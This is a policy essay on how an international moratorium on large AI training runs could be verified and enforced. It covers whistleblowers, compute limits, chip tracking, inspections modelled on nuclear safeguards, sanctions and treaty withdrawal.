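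Federal securities law already offers one route. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its employees can tell the SEC about false statements to investors, and the agency pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In the fraud study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the law often lets them share what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. A moratorium law could offer a similar share of the fine, though an engineer with several million dollars in stock would need a large reward to gain financially from reporting.

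### Telling another government

The laws above are written for employees who trust some authority at home. If the government itself has ordered the prohibited run, the employee would need to tell a foreign state or the treaty body, and would have little legal protection for doing so.

American trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, about a suspected crime. It does not mention foreign or international officials. Stealing a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A whistleblower could argue that reporting an illegal training run is not theft, but would have to do so in court. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign inspector may also violate export law. If the project is classified, a whistleblower can lawfully report it only to cleared officials, such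 as inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees.

An employee in China would be in greater danger, because giving state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation abroad can bring a life sentence. The authorities have wide discretion over what counts as either. Democracies also punish such disclosures. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he served 18 years in prison.

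The EU comes closest to giving whistleblowers a safe way to report above the national level. Under its whistleblower directive, a worker in France can lawfully report a company's breach of the AI Act to the European Commission, even if the report reveals trade secrets. But the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information, and it doesn't cover reports to the US or Chinese government or to a new treaty body.

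MIRI's draft treaty is meant to fill this gap. It counts whistleblowers among the treaty body's sources and would require every party to protect them from retaliation. That protection would work only if national laws stated that reporting to the treaty body is neither theft of trade secrets nor espionage. States would more readily accept a narrow exception, which may be enough. If an employee reveals where a training run is taking place, when it started and how many chips it uses, inspectors can begin their work without rivals learning anything that would help them build the model. Military laboratories would remain the hardest case, because even a location can be a state secret.

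The draft also lets the treaty body approach researchers without waiting for one to come forward. Its staff could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, keep track of where they work, and place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations. National governments would have to help. If several leading researchers suddenly moved to an unnamed employer, that would be a useful clue to hidden research, though tracking where scientists work is a serious intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong.

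Interviews work badly when the subjects fear their own government. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists in private. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the UN's terms. The refusals looked like evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. If an AI researcher refused to talk, inspectors could not tell from the refusal alone whether the researcher was hiding an illegal training run or was afraid of losing a job or going to prison.

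## How states would check on each other

A government that cheats can silence its regulator and most potential whistleblowers, so other states are unlikely to stop their own companies just because another state's regulator says that state is complying. They will want verification, meaning ways to check for themselves that the other state is keeping its promise. An honest government needs verification too, because otherwise it cannot prove that it isn't cheating.

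The United States and the Soviet Union once had trouble verifying a numerical limit. In 1974 they signed a treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but American officials suspected for years that some Soviet tests were larger. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and scientists disagreed about how strongly the rock under each test site absorbed them. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control. The treaty took effect in 1990.

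### The limits in chips and days

MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese inspectors at the site of an approved run, and training could start only after both had agreed in writing. Outside monitored facilities, the draft allows computing power equal to at most 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private owners.

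The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each second. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Could other states find the site? (Scher and colleagues) |
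|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Yes |

The sites in the middle of the table are the most worrying because a thousand chips could be enough to break the ban within a month, and foreign intelligence might not notice them.

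For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues get shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the table. Treaty drafters should probably use the shorter times, since anyone cheating would choose the faster method.

The draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Sixteen chips, which can lawfully go unmonitored, would reach that limit in six months by the slower estimate and 73 days by the faster one, so their owner could break the rule well within a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall to eight chips, but this would only double both times.

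### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits models that would have needed 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP at the start. At the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use, a run just under the limit after three years would match one that originally took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

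The treaty body could keep the permitted capability constant by dividing the limit by three every year. But the limit would then fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could reach that limit in 18 days. To keep pace, the permitted cluster would have to shrink to less than one H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers, which they don't want monitored, would eventually become dangerous.

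The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of this yearly factor, all between about three and four.

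Shortly before that revision, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a much higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. At that speed, the treaty body would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within 13 to 20 months. The estimate concerns catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Latecomers can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, so the figure is a good warning about how soon a small laboratory could reproduce today's models, but it probably exaggerates how fast anyone could surpass them under a cap.

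Nobody has a good estimate of how fast better algorithms are making AI training more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that efficiency improves several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. This is more encouraging for a treaty, because developers held below a cap might improve much more slowly.

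These rates also come from a period when researchers were free to publish. MIRI's draft would restrict such research and let monitored runs use only techniques on an approved list. An inspector who found an unlisted method would have evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. These restrictions should slow the decline in computation needed, but they can't rule out a sudden drop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

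### Declaring and tracking the chips

MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to send the treaty body a register of its large clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. States would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, because otherwise a state could report chips as scrapped and use them elsewhere.

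New chips are fairly easy to follow. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips, though he called the number speculative. Inspectors could track everything that leaves those factories. China is also building its own supply chain, which would need separate inspectors.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a managed slowdown, would trace them through the sales records of Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC and other companies. The plan's supplement on secret projects estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox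 write in their summary of the plan that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare.

The remaining 1.5% may still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which would put that total at about two million. If 1.5% of that stayed hidden, the equivalent of 30,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Even 0.1%, or 2,000 chips, could do it in about two weeks.

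A state that broke the limit could still be far from building superintelligence, because the limit is deliberately low. A run a thousand times larger would take those 30,000 chips more than two and a half years. Inspectors would have that long to find them, though better algorithms could shorten the time. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

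The smuggling figures also show how badly chip tracking can work when the buyer's country doesn't help. Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so even analysts who study the trade full-time can't estimate the total to within a factor of five. A treaty would help because it would require China to search too. But smuggled chips are the most poorly documented, and Beijing may not know where all of them are.

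### Looking for undeclared sites

A large data centre is hard to hide. By Scher's comparison, an H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a large town. Company announcements don't fully cover what is being built, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check. These can show a new building, cooling equipment and a power line, but not what the computers inside are doing, and small clusters may escape notice.

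Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking AI chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. A state cheating on a ban would have a strong reason to do the same, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

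A state that suspects a site in another state can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a place that the other state has not declared. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves these inspections, and its proactive decisions need the consent of every member. As worded, the rule seems to let either founding member, the United States or China, block an inspection of its own territory.

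*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a better rule in Article III of its treaty version for many countries, which lets a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. But no state had requested one by 2025, partly because it is embarrassing for a state to make an accusation that inspectors fail to confirm. An AI treaty might do better to give every party a fixed number of challenge inspections each year, so that using one would be routine.

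### Confirming what the chips are doing

Most declared chips would keep running existing models to answer users, which is called inference. Inspectors would have to make sure that these chips were not training a new model.

One method is to account for every chip's time. The data centre logs its jobs, inspectors confirm the log, and the unexplained time must be too short for an illegal run. This requires great accuracy. In a month, 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, so inspectors would have to account for at least 90% of the chips' time. But a cheat could spread a run over a year, in which the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99%. With 100,000 chips over a year, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

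Inspectors could test a log by repeating a small share of the jobs on other computers and comparing the results. If they picked 1% of the jobs at random, the chance of missing all of *k* false entries would be 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5% for 300 false entries. The inspectors must trust the computer that repeats the jobs to report honestly, and the company must trust it not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call building such a computer "a tall order".

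Limiting the connections between chips avoids some of this. In ordinary training, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas inference sends out little more than text. If inspectors let each rack of chips send only ten megabytes a second, one complete update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading any code. But researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less data, so the treaty body would have to keep testing whether the limit still worked.

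Chips might eventually be able to prove roughly where they are by sending signed replies to messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But the signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a government that owns the chip has plenty of time to try to extract the key. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting it as the main security problem.

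| Method | When it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Now, if states grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices for Plan A's inspected data centres | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Tamper-resistant processors added to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test, then time to install them | Scher and Thiergart |
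| Secure monitoring features inside new chips | 2 to 5 years, then time to make the chips | Scher and colleagues |

A full system could combine six largely separate layers of checks. One would use security features inside the chips, two would use monitoring devices attached to them, and three would depend on people, through methods such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. Each layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught. But several of the technical parts do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined government. One technique is meant to wipe the memory of a rack of chips and prove that it has been wiped. In an early trial, this took about a day and left a large amount of memory unwiped.

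Work on nearer-term designs has begun. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft open to correction by experts, proposes devices that copy network traffic, computers cut off from the internet to check it, and random sampling. Rodriguez and Cox say the hardware for Plan A would at first cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That would be a sensible use of the talks even if neither government wants a halt now, because the engineering takes years and a political decision might come quickly.

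AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states needn't wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading laboratories, with read-only access to internal messages, code and computing logs. They could question staff and use AI to search the records. Inspectors would very probably notice a large illegal run at a laboratory they had access to. They could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without supervision. To detect hidden laboratories, the proposal relies on chip records, satellites and electricity use, despite their gaps.

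*Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns that waiting will also make verification harder and more expensive as AI advances, and might make it impossible. Once a model is dangerous simply to run, inspectors can no longer rely on telling training from inference and have to check what people use the model for.

### Nuclear safeguards

The closest model for a permanent inspection system is the one the IAEA runs for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country must have its own system to account for its nuclear material. Plant operators measure the material they hold, and a national authority collects the figures and reports them to the IAEA. The agency compares the reports with the plants' records, measures some of the material itself, and uses cameras and seals to check that no material is moved between visits.

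Accountants on both sides look for a gap between the books and the stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If it measures 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for because of error, loss or theft.

The agency's own measurements matter because a country's records can be consistent but false. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency analysed samples from the site and concluded that there had been several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

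The same system failed in Iraq. The agency regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which is now in force in more than 140 countries. A country that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of key equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

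An AI treaty could divide the work as nuclear safeguards do, with the national regulator keeping the chip register and the treaty body auditing it. The treaty body would then have a chance to catch a weak regulator's errors. Cameras and seals would work on server racks much as they do on nuclear fuel stores. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and monitors over 700 facilities.

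Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which often passes through a plant as a liquid or powder. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3% of all the plutonium separated there since 1977. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan later attributed most of the gap to losses in waste, radioactive decay and similar causes. Each chip has a serial number, so measurement error cannot hide a missing one. Measuring how much computation a chip has done is much harder, and a 3% error in that figure would be far too large for a big data centre.

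Other differences make an AI treaty easier to cheat on than a nuclear one. Inspectors can discover that plutonium is missing by measuring the stock, but a chip used for illegal training stays in its rack. Training leaves no particles for inspectors to sample, and someone can copy the finished model onto a few disks. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, whereas 10,000 chips can pass the training limit in three days. An AI treaty would therefore need continuous monitoring at large sites, and 24 hours' notice of an inspection would be too long if the operator could delete the logs in that time.

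The Additional Protocol's wider reporting transfers better to AI. States could declare chip factories, large electricity contracts and data centres under construction, as well as finished clusters. Inspectors could then compare these records, and a contradiction between them could lead inspectors to a hidden site even if the chip register looked perfect.

Nuclear safeguards are a poor political precedent because the recognised nuclear powers exempted their weapons programmes, while a moratorium would have to constrain the strongest states first. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better one. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side watch the gates of a former missile plant on the other's territory for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh or scan large vehicles as they left, but had no right to enter the plant. They were looking for objects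 the size of a lorry, but inspectors at the gates of a data centre would learn little about the work done inside.

### Secrets, spies and surveillance

Verification requires a state to reveal things that its rivals would like to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with proving that something is not happening. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for checks that are "trusted, visible, and confidential", though it is hard to make them both visible and confidential.

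Companies will object that inspectors could steal their methods. AI Frontiers replies that inspection would change little, because employees already move between laboratories, publish research and can be bribed, and hackers can steal much of the rest. This is partly right, but it undermines some of the case for inspection. Giving more methods to a state that can already copy its rival's best ones brings it closer to building a dangerous model if the treaty collapses. Theft also takes effort and may fail, whereas an inspector with a password can read the code repository every day.

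MIRI's draft treaty is meant to limit what inspections reveal. Inspectors could examine data and code on site but could not take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The choice of what to restrict matters even more for secrecy, because inspectors can enforce a limit on computation without reading a company's research. States that feared for their secrets would therefore accept such a limit more easily than a ban on AI that improves AI.

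Governments will also suspect inspectors of spying, with some reason. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this fear through "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, but still requires it to try to show that it is complying. This would suit a visit to count chips in a military data centre, but would be much less useful for finding out what those chips had computed. A complete register of data centres would also help a rival choose targets in a war, and MIRI lists the ease of disabling chips as an advantage of gathering them in a few places.

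Many critics of Plan A feared an "Orwellian dystopia" of chip surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds with the story of a Washington insider. Whenever he described what he considered an obvious regulatory framework, technologists exasperated him by insisting that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The response is convincing for today's hardware, because a rule for owners of half a million dollars' worth of specialised chips is not much more intrusive than rules for owners of aircraft or explosives.

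The reply works less well for researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and their draft would restrict what these people may study and publish. They note that American law has restricted nuclear research since 1946, and argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Even if they are right, a government could still use a list of AI researchers against its critics. Scher considers the research ban hard to verify and one of the plan's weak points.

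Loosening the research ban would still leave a surveillance problem. If researchers kept reducing the computing power needed for training, the treaty body would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Watching tens of thousands of specialists is less intrusive, but it still needs limits that MIRI's draft leaves mostly to national law. At a minimum, inspectors should need a specific reason to question a researcher, an independent court should hear complaints, and the power to track people should lapse unless legislatures renew it.

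## What happens when a state breaks the treaty

Inspectors can discover a prohibited training run, but they cannot make a government end it. That is up to the other states, and how they should respond depends on whether the government was unable to control a company, let the company go ahead, or ran the project itself.

### From weak governments to secret programmes

A government that cannot control its companies lacks inspectors, money or the necessary laws, and may welcome foreign help. Russia was in this position in 1995, when it told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making ozone-destroying CFCs by the end of the year. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and the factories could not afford to convert. The parties arranged foreign funding to close the factories and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia ended production in 2000,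 about five years late.

A government that lets a company break the moratorium will usually claim that it didn't know or couldn't stop it. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. The government denied any part in it, pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a treaty party could protect a favoured AI laboratory in the same way. Offering to send foreign inspectors is a useful test of such claims, because a government that really lacks its own has little reason to refuse them.

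The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a government running the forbidden project itself. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then expanded its own work on them. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible.

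The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect. American and British experts later visited some of the civilian sites but never got into the main military laboratories.

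No Soviet regulator could have stopped a programme that the leadership had ordered, and a regulator would have no more power over a military AI laboratory. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private but imposed no penalty, because they wanted his reforms and their other arms talks with him to succeed.

### Help or punishment

Scholars have debated since the 1990s whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they can refuse to join, they help write the terms, and their officials find it easier to follow a rule than to keep reconsidering it. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time needed for big social or economic changes. They thought sanctions were too burdensome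 and too rare to hold a treaty together, and preferred openness, technical help and persistent talks.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In a deep treaty, a state gains more by cheating while the others comply, so deterring it takes a heavier punishment. A good compliance record under shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that states will comply with deep ones.

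An AI moratorium would be a shallow treaty for most countries. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up very little by promising not to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, and if it breaks the promise, the likely reason is a missing law or an uninspected data centre. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about such countries. For the United States and China, the treaty would be about as deep as treaties get, and the argument of Downs and his colleagues is much stronger in their case.

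A state can also use unclear wording to hide a deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed, and did not admit the violation until 1989. An AI laboratory could similarly describe one long training run as a series of experiments. Clear rules for counting training runs would leave governments fewer excuses for such violations and would also help those that intend to comply.

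### When cheating pays

A simple model shows what a penalty has to achieve. Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating, other states detect the cheating with probability *p*, and they then impose a penalty *F*. The government cheats if

*G* > *p* × *F*

If a government would gain 10 by breaking the treaty and face a penalty of 12 if caught, a 60% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 7.2. That is less than the gain, so the government cheats. At 90%, the expected penalty is 10.8, and it complies. The gain and the expected penalty are equal when the chance of detection is 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

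Suppose that 8 of the 12 penalty points come from losing access to foreign chips and computing power. If the country's own factories can make up for half of that loss, the total penalty falls from 12 to 8. The country then gains more from cheating than it loses, even if it is certain to be caught.

A forecast for China suggests that halving is plausible. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, compares a permissive American policy on chips and rented computing power with strict controls. If China's chip industry grows slowly, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under the permissive policy and 17 times under the strict one, so strict controls would reduce China's computing power relative to America's by about 70%. If China's chip industry does well, the United States would have three times China's computing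 power under the permissive policy and five times under the strict one, a reduction of only about 40%.

The timing of a penalty matters as much as its size. A government that had already built a superintelligence it could control might no longer need foreign chips or markets, so a penalty imposed afterwards might have no effect. If the penalty has an even chance of arriving in time, its expected value at 90% detection drops from 10.8 to 5.4.

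| Illustrative case, with a gain of 10 | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspections | 60% | 12 | 7.2 | Cheats |
| Strong inspections | 90% | 12 | 10.8 | Complies |
| Strong inspections, home-made chips | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | Cheats |
| Strong inspections, even chance that the penalty comes too late | 90% | 12 | 5.4 | Cheats |

The formula applies when a state that cheats keeps its gain even after being caught. If other states can stop the project in time, the cheating state loses the gain and also pays the penalty, so it will cheat only if (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*. With the original numbers, a 46% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it. Stopping a run early is therefore worth more than a large punishment later, which is much of the appeal of the more forceful proposals.

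Punishing states that comply also weakens deterrence. If a compliant state faces a 30% chance of the penalty and a cheating state faces a 90% chance, cheating adds only 60 percentage points to the risk, the same as if inspectors caught 60% of cheats and compliant states were never punished. Iran's leaders had grounds to complain of such punishment in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and restored sanctions even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later.

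How much a state gains by breaking the treaty depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance will see a very large gain, while those who expect to lose control of it will see none and need no threat to deter them, unless they fear that somebody else will build it first. Scher and colleagues therefore emphasize persuading leaders of the danger, though an agreement would still have to survive a change of leader.

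### What the law allows

International law gives the other states a series of responses, from talks to the end of the treaty.

**Consultation and help.** Under most arms treaties, the first response to a suspected violation is a request for an explanation. Consultation and help are enough if the two sides have counted a training run differently, or if a government lacks equipment and trained inspectors. The main danger is delay. Talks over the Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, lasted six years. An AI treaty could require the suspected run to stop during the talks.

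**A finding of non-compliance.** A body then has to decide whether the state has broken the treaty. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, but its board did not formally declare non-compliance until September 2005, because European governments were trying to negotiate. The process under MIRI's draft could be slower still, because the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as either could block an inspection. It would be better if the technical body determined the facts and the first consequences applied automatically unless a large majority of members objected.

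**Loss of benefits.** A treaty can withdraw the privileges of membership. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. That was a light penalty for such a crime. An AI treaty could withhold chips and access to approved data centres, which would be a much heavier penalty, at least for a country that had to import them.

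**Suspension for material breach.** Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it alone. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. A single party may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament can under a disarmament treaty. A large illegal training run would very likely be a breach of this kind.

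Suspending the treaty is a poor way to protect a moratorium, because it also frees the states that complied to start training. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Russia kept the missile, and both countries were free to build more. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows partial suspension, so the drafters of an AI treaty could let members stop supplying the violator with chips while the ban on training remained in force for everyone.

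**Countermeasures.** A state injured by another's breach may suspend one of its own obligations towards that state until the breach ends. It could suspend an aviation agreement, for example, or freeze the other government's assets. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, it must first call on the other state to comply. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve the threat or use of force. Many unfriendly acts don't have to meet these conditions because they break no obligation, such as refusing to sell chips to a country the government never promised to supply.

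**Sanctions.** The UN Security Council can order every country to cut trade with a violator, but its five permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and each can veto sanctions against itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Once a participant complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

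Governments can also impose sanctions without the UN. Gary Hufbauer and three co-authors examined 204 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and judged about a third at least partly successful. That figure depends on their judgment of how much the sanctions contributed to each result, and other scholars count far fewer successes. A government must also be willing to accept the consequences of imposing sanctions. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back new sanctions and export controls over Chinese cyberespionage in 2025 for fear of upsetting a trade truce. An administration with that fear might also hold back over a disputed chip count.

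### North Korea's withdrawal

A state can also leave the treaty. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The state judges this for itself, though it must explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, a month after the IAEA had asked to inspect two sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had made. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and the next year agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors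 and in January 2003 declared that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over it at the time. It ordered the first broad set in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and nearly four years after the withdrawal. The sanctions have been severe, but North Korea has kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

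An AI treaty would leave less time to respond. At the working speed assumed in the last section, 100,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ operations in the first month after a withdrawal took effect, a hundred times the limit. A notice period would help only if inspectors stayed until it ended and the departing state gave up its large clusters or let the inspectors disable them before leaving. A state leaving to use its chips would probably refuse, but its refusal would give the other states a clear warning.

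MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to states outside the treaty to discourage withdrawal. But a treaty cannot bind a state that has left it. If a former member had its own chips, this rule would only be a policy of the remaining members and would give them no legal right to seize anything.

### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met the agreed standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A government that failed to regulate its AI companies properly would therefore hurt its exporters in other industries too.

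Aviation already has a similar penalty for countries that fall short of international standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its aviation authority did not meet those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. Mexico changed its laws and trained more staff, with American help, and regained its rating in September 2023. Both those who favour penalties and those who favour assistance could cite this case, because the restriction gave Mexico's government a reason to fix the problems and American assistance helped it do so.

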